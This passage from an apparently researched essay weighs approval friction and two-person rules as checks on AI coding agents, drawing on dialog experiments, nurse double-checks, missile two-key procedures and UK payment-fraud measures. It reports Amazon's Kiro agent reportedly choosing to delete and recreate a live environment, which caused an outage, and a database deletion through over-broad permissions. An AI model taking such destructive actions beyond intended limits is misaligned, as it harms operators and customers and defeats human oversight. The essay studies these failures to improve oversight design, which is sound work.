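Retyping the publisher's name did make people more aware of what they were installing. Of the 30 people who installed the suspicious software after the wait, 14 could not pick out the publisher's name from a list afterwards. Of the 31 who installed it after retyping the name, only 8 could not. The other 23 had typed a misspelled name that they later recognised, and had still installed the software. In pilot tests, people who noticed the name but installed the software anyway often said that their antivirus program would protect them. Retyping the name gave people no reason to doubt that protection. An approver who trusts the backups could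 likewise read the name of the production database, type it correctly and delete the database.

### Longer waits and harmless requests

In a second experiment, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues compared a five-second wait with a ten-second one. The 573 participants saw a dialog requesting extra permissions for a game. For some, the permission was to store a website cookie, which is harmless, and for others it was to access every file on the computer.

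| Version of the dialog | Did not grant access to all files | Did not grant the harmless cookie |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 49% | 43% |
| Highlighted text and five-second wait | 73% | 64% |
| Highlighted text and ten-second wait | 81% | 76% |
| Retype the permission | 93% | 77% |

The ten-second wait had a higher catch rate than the five-second one, but it put people off the harmless request about as much as the dangerous one, which suggests that many of them gave up without judging the request. Retyping separated the two requests better, though it also put off most people with a harmless request. The groups were small, with 28 to 37 people in each except the one that saw the plain version. Only retyping beat the plain dialog by more than chance could easily explain, and only when Bravo-Lillo and colleagues counted just the people who had granted access without knowing what they were allowing.

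An approver who refuses everything catches every harmful action, but a developer whose agent never gets anything approved will soon bypass the prompts. A company that tests friction on its own approval prompts therefore also needs to count refusals of harmless actions.

### Noticing a change after many repetitions

Both of those experiments showed each person one dialog. In the third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 people to dismiss as many dialogs as they could in five minutes. At first only the "yes" button worked, and a line of text counted the dialogs dismissed so far. After about two and a half minutes, that line changed to an instruction to press "no", which let anyone still reading it finish the study early.

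With the plain dialog, 14% of people pressed "no" the first time the instruction appeared, and 61% never did. The share who pressed it the first time was 59% among people who had to wait five seconds each time, 58% among those who had to swipe, and 74% among those who had to retype the line. Retyping may lead more people to press "no" than waiting does, but this is uncertain because each version had only about 100 people and the researchers did not test that comparison.

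Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed one group the plain dialog only 22 times before the instruction appeared. In that group, 13% noticed the instruction immediately, almost the same share as among people who had seen the dialog many more times. Attention had apparently fallen about as far as it would within 22 repetitions. An agent can show its user that many prompts early in a session.

Making the text more conspicuous helped only while the design was new. Yellow lettering on a black background had cut suspicious installations to 39% in the installer experiment. After long repetition, 15% of people noticed the yellow-and-black instruction, about the same share as with the plain dialog.

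A dialog whose appearance keeps changing might hold attention better than one that is merely bright. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite research in which a new design revived people's attention, which faded again when the old design returned. Anthony Vance, a Brigham Young University professor who has studied why people ignore security alerts, advises making small but noticeable changes so that alerts are harder to ignore (CIO, 2017). People also seem to carry their habituation from ordinary notifications over to warnings that look similar, so a deletion prompt with the same layout as fifty routine prompts may get no more attention than they did. This evidence doesn't establish how long a changing design keeps working, and an approver who notices the prompt still has to understand the command.

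A year later, in *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment and, to measure the decline, added people who had seen the dialog only a few times. With no added friction, heavy repetition cut the share of people who noticed the change to a third. Some of the more demanding designs also became less effective, but with the two that made people interact with the changing text, people noticed the change as often after many repetitions as after few. This is the best evidence that required effort can keep working as attention fades, though the experiment covered a few minutes of repetition, not months of work.

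Swiping also got faster with practice, from a median of 37 seconds the first time to under five seconds once people had learned it. Even then, it added three or four seconds to each dialog.

The results may overstate how well friction works. People who found the obstacles annoying had more reason to try the "no" button, and pressing it had no downside for them. On the other hand, people often take more risks in an experiment than in daily life, as Bravo-Lillo points out in the dissertation *Improving Computer Security Dialogs*. In an earlier banking study that Bravo-Lillo and colleagues describe, two-thirds of participants playing a role ignored every sign that the site was unsafe, compared with a third of those using their own passwords. That supports the suspicion that Anthropic's testers were less careful than real developers because none of their own code was at stake.

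### Thinking before the AI answers

Research on AI-assisted decisions took up a similar idea, called cognitive forcing functions, which require people to reason about a problem before they see the AI's recommendation. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, which found that such functions can make people less likely to accept wrong advice, though they often make the system somewhat harder to use. With an approval prompt, by contrast, the approver normally sees the agent's proposed command first and then decides whether anything is wrong with it.

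Su and colleagues wanted to know whether the benefit comes from the delay or from what people do during it. They recruited 398 people to write an essay of at least 200 words about the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. Everyone then judged eight short AI-generated passages about the same sources without help from AI. Half of the passages contained an error.

One group wrote without AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot throughout. In the engagement group, an assistant would discuss the essay but would not write any of it until an AI classifier judged that the draft stated a position and gave a supporting argument. The waiting group had the same restricted assistant, but it unlocked after the same number of minutes as it had for someone in the engagement group, regardless of how much the waiting participant had written.

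| Group | Minutes spent writing | Minutes spent judging passages | Errors spotted | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 22.6 | 21.0 | 45% | None |
| Ordinary chatbot | 23.3 | 22.2 | 49% | 3.4 |
| Wait, then unlock | 27.6 | 20.3 | 53% | 5.4 |
| Engage, then unlock | 28.0 | 17.4 | 49% | 7.7 |

The share of errors spotted is calculated from figures reported by Su and colleagues, who found no significant difference between the engagement group and either the waiting or the chatbot group. The engagement group judged the passages about three minutes faster than the waiting group and nearly five minutes faster than the chatbot group. When the engagement group spotted an error, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, against 78% for the chatbot group. The figure for the waiting group was 84%, and chance could explain the gap between that and the engagement group's result.

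The most important result for designers of approval prompts is that every group missed about half of the errors. Requiring people to think first made them check faster but did not help them catch more. Faster checking is somewhat useful because it gives people less reason to turn the checks off, but this result is much weaker than the one from the installer dialogs.

The comparison between waiting and engaging also has flaws. Su and colleagues recruited the waiting group later instead of assigning people to it at random with the others, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Because of a software fault, 14 of the 94 people in the waiting group did not get the unlock they were due. People in that group could also read, write or talk to the assistant while they waited, so they did not have to sit idle.

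But many of them hadn't used the time to write. When the assistant unlocked for the 60 people in the waiting group who had not yet submitted their essays, 38 had not written a position and a supporting argument, and 16 had not written anything. Some were probably still reading the sources. A timer runs the same way whether a person is reading or has opened another window, whereas a condition on the draft requires at least some of the work.

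The engagement group rated the task as needing more effort than the chatbot group did (5.2 against 4.5 on a seven-point scale), but reported no more frustration or disruption to their writing. Nine of the 107 never met the condition. Of the 98 who did, only 46 then asked the assistant to write anything.

### Padding a prompt with repeated letters

People were less patient with the obstacles that Chen and Gero tested. The researchers asked 24 people to write eight paragraphs each, of 50 to 80 words: one alone, one with an ordinary chatbot, and six with a chatbot that had an added constraint. Afterwards, participants rated how much the writing felt like their own on a five-point scale.

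| Constraint | Rise in sense of ownership, compared with the ordinary chatbot | How some people responded |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts needed at least 20 words, and answers were about half as long as the prompt | 1.9 | Padded their prompts |
| The user had to draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.0 | Put their own ideas into the conversation earlier |
| The answer was visible only while the user held down four keys | 1.0 | Asked for shorter answers |
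| The answer disappeared after 15 seconds and the user had to reveal it again | 1.2 | Asked for one sentence at a time |
| The chatbot gave one sentence per turn | 1.4 | Split the task into many small requests |
| The chatbot only asked questions | 2.3 | Developed the argument themselves, or complained that they needed facts |

All six constraints made people slower and increased their workload. A paragraph took 3.2 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, and the 20-word minimum more than doubled that. Every constraint made the task slower than writing without AI. An approval process can have the same problem. If checking an agent's work takes longer than doing the work, a sensible developer will either stop using the agent or stop checking.

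The chatbot that only asked questions had the clearest effect on memory. When people later tried to reproduce their paragraphs, their average score was 0.38 out of 1 with the ordinary chatbot, 0.78 with the question-only chatbot, and 0.88 for the paragraph they had written alone. Having to draft an answer first did not clearly improve recall, though it added the least frustration of the six.

People complained most about effort they thought gained them nothing. One said that writing 100 words to get 50 back was a bad trade. Another said that having to reveal an answer again before finishing it was a waste of time. The first participant also found that repeatedly losing access made them think about the missing text instead of their argument.

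Some people met the 20-word minimum without thinking any harder. One added long strings of repeated letters to an ordinary request, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had already written. Chen and Gero had expected this kind of workaround and built in a check against repetition, but it did not stop the behavior. An approval prompt that requires a typed reason would face the same problem. An approver in a hurry could type "needed for task" every time or copy the agent's own explanation into the box. The log would then contain a reason for every action but no evidence that the approver had thought about any of them.

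The sample was small, the tasks were short, and Chen and Gero measured involvement in writing rather than the ability to catch errors. They had also tried hiding the answer for a long fixed period, a kind of friction that matters for approvals, but left it out because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and risked feeling like a punishment.

### Waiting with nothing to read

Tan and colleagues tested the effect of waiting alone, in a study of slow chatbots rather than safeguards. They had 240 people complete three short writing or advice tasks with the same AI model, which began showing its answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

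The delay made no detectable difference to how many prompts people sent, how often they copied the chatbot's text or how demanding they found the work. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay and commented on it, 63 said it made little or no difference. Only five, all of whom had waited nine seconds, described using the time productively, for instance to reread the instructions or plan their next question. Twelve changed how they worked, for example by putting more into each prompt to avoid waiting again, and seven of those had the 20-second delay.

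People did rate the chatbot's answers as more thoughtful after a longer wait, at 6.1 on a seven-point scale after 9 or 20 seconds, compared with 5.8 after two seconds. About a third of those who commented took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, although the extra seconds were artificial and the model was the same throughout.

This side effect would be unwelcome in an approval system. If an agent's request appears after a pause, perhaps under a message that the system is analysing the risk, the approver may assume that something has already checked the command and look at it less carefully. The difference in ratings was small, and Tan and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted more wrong answers. They leave agents that work for minutes or hours to future research. A system that imposes a delay can easily avoid the risk by showing the command before the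 wait starts.

That order would also match the installer experiments, in which the suspicious name was on screen for all five seconds and highlighted for about the last three. As with the hospital's identity screen, people could check the name almost at a glance, and the wait probably worked by stopping them from clicking before they had looked. Five seconds is too short to work out what a long script does, and these experiments give no evidence that a longer wait would get people to try.

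### Testing friction on an agent's approvals

An experiment on approvals could combine Anthropic's method with the installer designs. Each tester would review a long series of harmless requests, followed by one dangerous command. One group would get the ordinary one-click prompt. For a second group, the approve button would stay disabled for five seconds while the prompt highlighted the target. A third group would have to type the target's name to approve. The refuse button would work immediately for everyone, as it did in the installer dialogs, so that friction never discouraged a refusal.

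Some testers, chosen at random, should also see the dangerous command early in the session, because *Harder to Ignore?* found the main advantage of required effort only after repetition. Testers should also be able to turn the prompts off. Participants in the experiments with installers and repeated dialogs could not do this, but a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with prompts off.

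Such an experiment would need only about 140 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting friction that doubles the refusal rate, if 13.6% of testers refuse the dangerous command with the ordinary prompt. Late in a session, when the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers was only about 5%, detecting a doubling would take about 430 people per version, and nine in ten testers would still approve the command.

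## Second approvers: missile crews, medicine checks and Amazon's production changes

A forced wait or a typed name leaves the decision with the person who may be getting it wrong, while a two-person rule brings in somebody else. Locks and separate logins can prevent anyone from acting alone, but nothing guarantees that the second person will notice an error. Evidence from hospitals and software companies suggests that they often don't.

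### Two keys out of one person's reach

The best-known two-person rule comes from the US Air Force, which uses it to keep any individual from launching a nuclear weapon, whether by accident or on purpose. Two officers in an underground launch centre control a group of Minuteman missiles. When an order to launch arrives, they follow these steps:

1. The officers open a safe with two locks. Each of them can open only one lock, so neither can reach the contents alone.
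2. They take out a sealed envelope that holds a verification code and compare it with the code in the order. Both must agree that the order is valid.
3. Each officer inserts a launch key, and they turn the keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
4. The crew of another launch centre checks the code and turns its own two keys.

An officer who panicked or took a bribe could not launch a missile without the other three.

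The officers check only that the order is genuine. When Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president, the Air Force discharged him. A US president can order a launch without anyone else's consent, so the two-person rule binds only the people who carry out the decision. Approvals for agents can have the same gap. If a colleague confirms only that a deletion request came from the right developer's account, the request has two approvals, but perhaps nobody has checked which database it will delete.

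How much the second person needs to know depends on what the rule is for. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and deliberately crashed the plane. Many airlines then required two people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. An attendant can't judge how well a pilot is flying but can raise the alarm or open the door. German airlines had dropped the practice by 2017. For nuclear work, the Air Force requires each person to know the task well enough to spot the other's incorrect procedure.

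Software can enforce the rule without physical keys. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm, lets customers name a team of approvers and set how many of them must agree before anyone can take certain actions, such as opening a vault of backups. Each approver responds through their own login, and the request expires if too few respond.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

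Hospitals use a second person mainly to catch errors. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it to a patient, and some children's hospitals require this for most drugs. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 13 studies of the practice and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no statistically significant effect, and the third measured only how often nurses did the checks. None of the 13 measured harm to patients.

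The weaker studies look more favourable, though the way they counted errors makes their results less convincing. A 1992 trial covering 129,234 doses on three geriatric wards recorded 2.1 errors per 1,000 doses when two nurses checked and 3.0 when one did. But the count relied partly on staff reporting their own errors, and errors fell on every ward during the trial. In a later trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of the other group. People tend to under-report their errors, so this method favoured double-checking. Even so, the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers allowed for some nurses giving many of the injections.

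The best controlled evidence comes from a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong drug. Seven of the 21 pairs who had to double-check noticed the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 pairs who did not. All the double-checking pairs noticed the wrong drug, compared with about half of the others. This suggests that a second nurse helps, although the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may simply take more care with insulin. Most of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose, and in some of those pairs the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had voiced a doubt.

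Researchers distinguish between independent and primed checks. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the chart, works out the dose and examines the syringe before hearing the first nurse's conclusion. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on some of the answer, perhaps by saying "this is five milligrams, can you check it?" The second nurse then tends to look for five milligrams and find it. In the simulation, pairs who checked independently caught both errors more often than pairs who used primed checks.

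Some of the same researchers then studied how nurses check medicines on real wards. In 2016, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of those doses and described the procedure in detail, with a flow chart.

| How nurses checked the 3,563 doses | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
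| Independently, as the policy required | 36 | 1.0% |
| With at least one step primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incompletely, or not at all | 231 | 6.5% |

The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, so errors were common and many were minor. They found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without one. After they adjusted for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the plausible range was from 35% lower to 21% higher. The result doesn't rule out a modest benefit, and it doesn't show whether independent checks work, because the nurses did only 36 of them.

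Double-checking did seem to help when it was optional. Nurses chose to ask a colleague to check 416 of the other 1,577 doses, and they made 29 errors per 100 doses with a check, compared with 37 without. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which suggests that people sought a second opinion when they were unsure. Some of the difference in error rates may also reflect which nurses asked and when. A developer who asks a colleague about a doubtful command may likewise benefit more from the check than one who has to ask about every command. But a developer who is confidently wrong won't ask, so some actions may still need a compulsory check.

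The compulsory checks in Sydney took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. That is nearly sixty times as long as clinicians took to retype a patient's initials, gender and age in Adelman's trial. Across the hospital, the checks took about 133 hours of nursing time a day, at a cost of A$2.7 million a year.

Other simulations suggest that nurses can double-check a medicine without catching the error. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, observers recorded 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses reviewed the wrong step together and did not notice the mistake. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a training exercise with planted hazards, participants completed a median of one of the seven items on the double-check list.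 Hospital records may not reveal this, because two signatures look the same whether the second nurse checked the dose or trusted a colleague. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the procedure, makes the same point about records. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the causes.

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American non-profit, accepts that good studies of independent double checks are scarce but still recommends them for selected high-risk drugs. It took this position in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, a reply to Koyama and colleagues. A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, is weak evidence against selective checking. Units that double-checked only high-risk drugs were far more likely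 to report frequent errors than units that double-checked every drug. However, the units reported their own errors, and those with no double-check at all did not report significantly more errors than those that checked every drug, which would be odd if the checks explained the difference.

### Two checkers with one belief

A second check adds less protection when it depends on the first. Suppose two nurses each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the second nurse misses 20% of the errors the first one missed, so only 4% get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If the second nurse simply accepts the first one's answer, both miss the same errors and 20% still get through, as many as with one nurse.

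Most real cases fall between these extremes. If *m* is the share of errors each checker misses, and *s* is the share of the first checker's misses that the second is bound to repeat, then:

errors that get past both = m × (s + (1 − s) × m)

| Share of misses the second checker is bound to repeat | Errors that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| A quarter | 8% |
| Half | 12% |
| All | 20% |

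Even if the second checker is certain to repeat only a quarter of the first one's misses, twice as many errors get through as if the two checkers were fully independent. The Revlon payment is at the far end of the table, because three people approved it based on the same misunderstanding.

The formula assumes that people check as carefully together as they would alone. They may be less careful together, since each can count on the other to catch what they miss. If two people each relaxed enough to miss 45% of errors, about 20% would get past both even if their misses were unrelated, so the pair would do no better than one careful person.

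Checkers can also miss the same errors without talking to each other, because some errors are harder to see. Anthropic's test of approval prompts gives a rare measurement of this, because its human testers and its classifier judged the same dangerous commands separately. The testers refused 13.6% of all the commands, so they would have refused about 16 of the 116 that the classifier allowed if their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's. They refused only 6. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance, so a reviewer's average catch rate probably overstates how much they add as a second check.

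A second approver also adds little if both approvers are poor at the task. If two people each independently refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, at least one of them would refuse about 25%. That is nearly double the catch rate of a single approver, but three-quarters of the commands would still run.

### Kiro and the missing second approval

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, change a live system that customers used to explore their AWS costs. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, says the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment" and the service was interrupted for 13 hours. The report is based on accounts from four people familiar with the event.

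Amazon normally required a second approval for changes of this kind. Hart (2026), in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (The Verge), describes this as sign-off from two humans, while Rosner-Uddin describes it as approval from a second person. These are probably the same rule, with the engineer who runs the agent counted as one of the two. The rule did not apply in December because Kiro was working with its operator's permissions, which allowed changes without a colleague's approval.

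Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. The two accounts compare as follows:

| | Rosner-Uddin's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | User error, in the form of a misconfigured role that could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand |
| Extent | A 13-hour interruption | A "brief" interruption to one service in one of 39 regions, with no customer enquiries |
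| Other incidents | At least one more outage involving an Amazon AI tool | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* identifies the tool in the other incident as Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Before its rebuttal, Amazon had claimed only that this incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", according to a later Financial Times article that SoylentNews (2026) reposted. Neither side has published the internal report on the December outage, so outsiders can't settle the details. The Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, and Amazon sells both Kiro and the cloud service that Kiro interrupted.

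However, the two accounts of the cause are compatible. The role's settings determined what Kiro could do, and Kiro selected an action within those limits. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI a "coincidence". An engineer with the same role could have deleted the same system, though it seems less likely that one would have wanted to. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue without intervening and that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable" (OODA Loop's *Multiple AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*).

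Under either account, the lesson is that an agent working through its operator's login inherits every exemption the operator has. A company may let a trusted engineer skip the second approval because that engineer knows the system and rarely deletes things, but neither reason applies to the agent. Agents therefore need their own logins, with approval rules that don't depend on who started them. PocketOS lost its database because of similarly excessive permissions, as a token that Crane had created to manage web domains could also delete volumes.

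After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for "production access", but it does not explain whether the colleague reviews each change or only the request to get into the live system. A colleague who saw "delete and recreate the environment" beside the name of a live customer system would probably ask why, but they would not see what the agent was doing if they had only approved an engineer's access for the afternoon.

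Agents also make it harder to say who the second person is. If an agent writes a change and an engineer approves it, a company could count the engineer as the reviewer, as it would for a colleague's change. It could then conclude that it has followed its two-person rule, although only one person has looked at the change. A two-person rule for agents has to count only people.

### Senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes

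Amazon's retail business tightened its approvals in March 2026, just after its website and shopping app went down for nearly six hours because of what the company called an erroneous "software code deployment". Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change, according to a report that SoylentNews reposted. A briefing note for a meeting that week referred to a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* notes that Amazon had always reviewed code, and that the new part was a separate requirement for AI's output.

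Amazon played down AI's part here too. According to Fortune (2026), it said publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause was a user error that its systems had let spread too widely. CNBC reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI from the document before the meeting. *Amazon Imposes 90-Day Code Safety Reset After Retail Outages*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that Amazon blamed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It also reports that the company temporarily required two-person reviews for code changes to its most critical systems.

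If that explanation is right, the engineer made a mistaken judgment, and a second approver would have helped only by knowing that the wiki was out of date. An approver who checked the same wiki would have agreed with the agent. A senior engineer is more likely than a colleague of the same rank to know that the wiki is outdated, which is a good reason to ask for a senior approver.

The rule also depends on somebody identifying which changes are AI-assisted. An engineer in a hurry has an incentive not to mention the AI, and the label becomes less useful as agents write more of the code. A rule based on what a change could destroy is harder to avoid, and it would also cover bad changes that people write without AI.

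### Whether reviewers can keep up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen to second approval when agents write most of the code. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had roughly met that goal and attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI.

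The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A person's review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
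| An automated review by AI | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Similarly, the checks in Sydney still took place but had changed in character. Some silent approvals may follow a careful reading, but a doubling with no rise in comments suggests that reviewers had no more attention to give.

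Some evidence is more reassuring. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were as likely as others to get a human review. The AI-attributed ones drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer to complete after the first human review. The company merged roughly the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes did not rise.

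These figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they are a poor guide to high-stakes actions. He and colleagues warn that the figures miss outages and defects that surface later. A company that deleted one production database in a year would see almost no change in either rate, and reverting a pull request doesn't restore deleted data. The study also covers a single company with unlimited AI budgets, so the pressure on reviewers may be milder elsewhere.

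The same data can be used to estimate roughly how many approvals Amazon's reported rule would require. The study's sample included 163 developers in the lowest engineering grade and 181 in the senior, staff and principal grades above it. The average active developer opened about 44 pull requests in April 2026. If developers in the lowest grade had matched that average and needed a senior colleague to approve every pull request, each senior engineer would have had about 40 a month to approve, or roughly two per working day. At the early-2025 rate of 21 pull requests per developer, each would have had 19 a month.

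Two a day is manageable, but these engineers were also writing more code and reviewing one another's. The typical reviewer was commenting on three a month. Amazon may have fewer senior engineers to spare. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* (2026) reports that the company has laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025, and quotes a longstanding employee calling the daily workload "untenable". Amazon disputes that the job cuts caused the rise in outages.

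The company that He and colleagues studied coped by sending more changes to AI reviewers, and late in the period it began to approve some automatically. When one agent writes a change and another reviews it, the change can reach customers without any person having read it. The two agents may also miss the same errors, particularly if they run on the same model. These risks may be acceptable for changes that are easy to reverse, so a company could reserve its second human approver for deletions, payments and changes to permissions. These are few enough for the approver to examine the target before hearing what the first person concluded.

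### Two people for one face

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, as a passport gate does.

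The word "separately" requires the independence that the nurses in Sydney rarely achieved. The Act's introductory text is less demanding, since it allows the system's operator to be one of the two people and suggests that automatic logs of the separate verifications could be enough. A log can record that two people confirmed a match, but not whether one already knew the other's answer. Both people also start from the face the system proposed, which primes them equally. A stricter procedure would show each person several similar faces without revealing which one the system had picked.

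Under the Act, the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so much of the rule's practical effect depends on how often governments use the exception.

Article 14(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law that entered into force six days earlier postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new date for remote biometric identification is 2 December 2027.

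## British bank transfers: payee checks, scam warnings and payment holds

Someone about to send money to a fraudster usually has no second approver, and often the only other person involved is the fraudster. The payer wrongly believes the payment is legitimate, so they honestly answer yes when asked "Are you sure?" British banks have added several kinds of friction to such payments. Since October 2024 they have had to refund eligible victims, which gives them a financial reason to find out what works.

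The industry calls this crime authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the customer authorises the payment and pushes the money to the recipient. The fraudster may pose as a seller, an investment adviser, the tax office or the victim's own bank. Asking the customer to prove their identity again doesn't stop the fraud, since the right customer is making the payment. Victims in the UK lost £460 million in 2023, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a study for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), which oversees the UK's payment networks.

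Victims can rarely reverse the payment. Most of these transfers go through Faster Payments, which delivers money almost immediately, and criminals then move it on through "mule" accounts that they control or borrow. Since the refund rule began, the banks that sent the money have recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims. Any measure to stop the fraud therefore has to act before the money leaves.

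### From the name check to the hold

When a payer sets up a transfer, Confirmation of Payee first checks whether the name they typed matches the name on the receiving account and tells them the result. The largest banks introduced it from 2020, and later extensions brought its coverage to around 99% of Faster Payments transactions. The payer can still continue if the names don't match.

The payee check catches slips such as a mistyped account number. It can also catch a mistaken judgment, because the answer comes from the recipient's bank and not from the fraudster. Suppose a homeowner receives an invoice that appears to be from their builder but gives a fraudster's account number. If that account is in another name, the homeowner finds out before paying. Someone buying a laptop that doesn't exist may see no mismatch, because the account does belong to the person they mean to pay.

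According to 2020 industry figures reproduced in *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023), scams that redirect a payment to the wrong person, like the false invoice, made up about 22% of cases but 65% of the money lost. Purchase scams, like the missing laptop, made up 64% of cases but 13% of the money, at about £800 each. The name check therefore applies to a minority of cases but most of the losses, at least given how fraudsters operated when the check was new. But a fraudster who has won the payer's trust can explain a mismatch in advance, perhaps by saying that the business uses a relative's account.

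The payer may then see a warning. Some banks told Frontier Economics that they used to trigger warnings by payment size and now also consider the likely type of scam and the customer's risk. Axiom Economics' *Using Behavioural Economics to Understand and Prevent Authorised Push Payments Fraud* (2025), another report for the PSR, explains why the type of scam matters. Someone tempted by a bargain needs to ask whether the price is plausible, while someone paying a supposed official needs to check the official's credentials.

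Axiom Economics also expects customers to get used to warnings if banks show one on every payment. Some people have already decided to pay by the time they reach the payment screen and want to finish quickly. A warning might work better on the marketplace or messaging app where they met the fraudster, but the bank doesn't control those.

If a payment looks risky, the bank may ask what it is for, or a member of a specialist team may phone the customer. Bank staff describe the aim as "breaking the spell". This call is the closest thing to a two-person rule, because the employee knows how scams work and hasn't been talking to the fraudster. But the employee learns about the payment from the victim, who may repeat the fraudster's story in good faith. One common scam also begins with a call from somebody claiming to work for the bank, so a careful customer has reason to distrust the real caller.

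Finally, the bank can hold the payment. Banks normally have to complete a transfer by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have let a bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud wait until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. According to Frontier Economics' technical report, the government wanted to give banks time to investigate complex cases while disrupting genuine payments as little as possible.

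A deceived payer still wants the payment to go through during the hold, unlike a customer who spots an unwanted deletion during Railway's 48-hour wait. The hold helps if the bank uses it to investigate the receiving account, or if the payer mentions the payment to a friend. It also counters the false deadlines that many fraudsters set to stop their victims from thinking.

### Eight versions of a banking app

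Akesson and colleagues tested several of these ideas in an online experiment. They recruited 15,888 UK adults, of whom 8,958 finished. Each participant received three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook Marketplace and an overdue tax bill. One of the three, chosen at random, was fraudulent and contained clues such as clumsy wording or an odd email address. Participants earned a little money for making genuine payments and lost money for paying the fraudster or cancelling a genuine payment.

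The researchers randomly gave each person one of eight versions of a mobile banking app. The ordinary version had warnings like those banks were already using. Some versions added messages that stressed how much the payer could lose. Others added prominent buttons for cancelling the payment, saving it for later or calling the bank. Half the versions asked extra questions about the payment and showed warnings mainly when it looked risky.

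| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary warnings | 22% | 57% |
| Ordinary warnings and messages about losses | 18% | 51% |
| Ordinary warnings and buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Ordinary warnings, messages and buttons | 8% | 37% |
| Targeted warnings | 23% | 65% |
| Targeted warnings and messages about losses | 22% | 67% |
| Targeted warnings and buttons | 4% | 50% |
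| Targeted warnings, messages and buttons | 6% | 49% |

Akesson and colleagues estimated that the messages about losses reduced fraudulent payments by 18%, and that targeted warnings with buttons reduced them by 81%. Targeting alone did not prevent fraud, but it let more genuine payments through.

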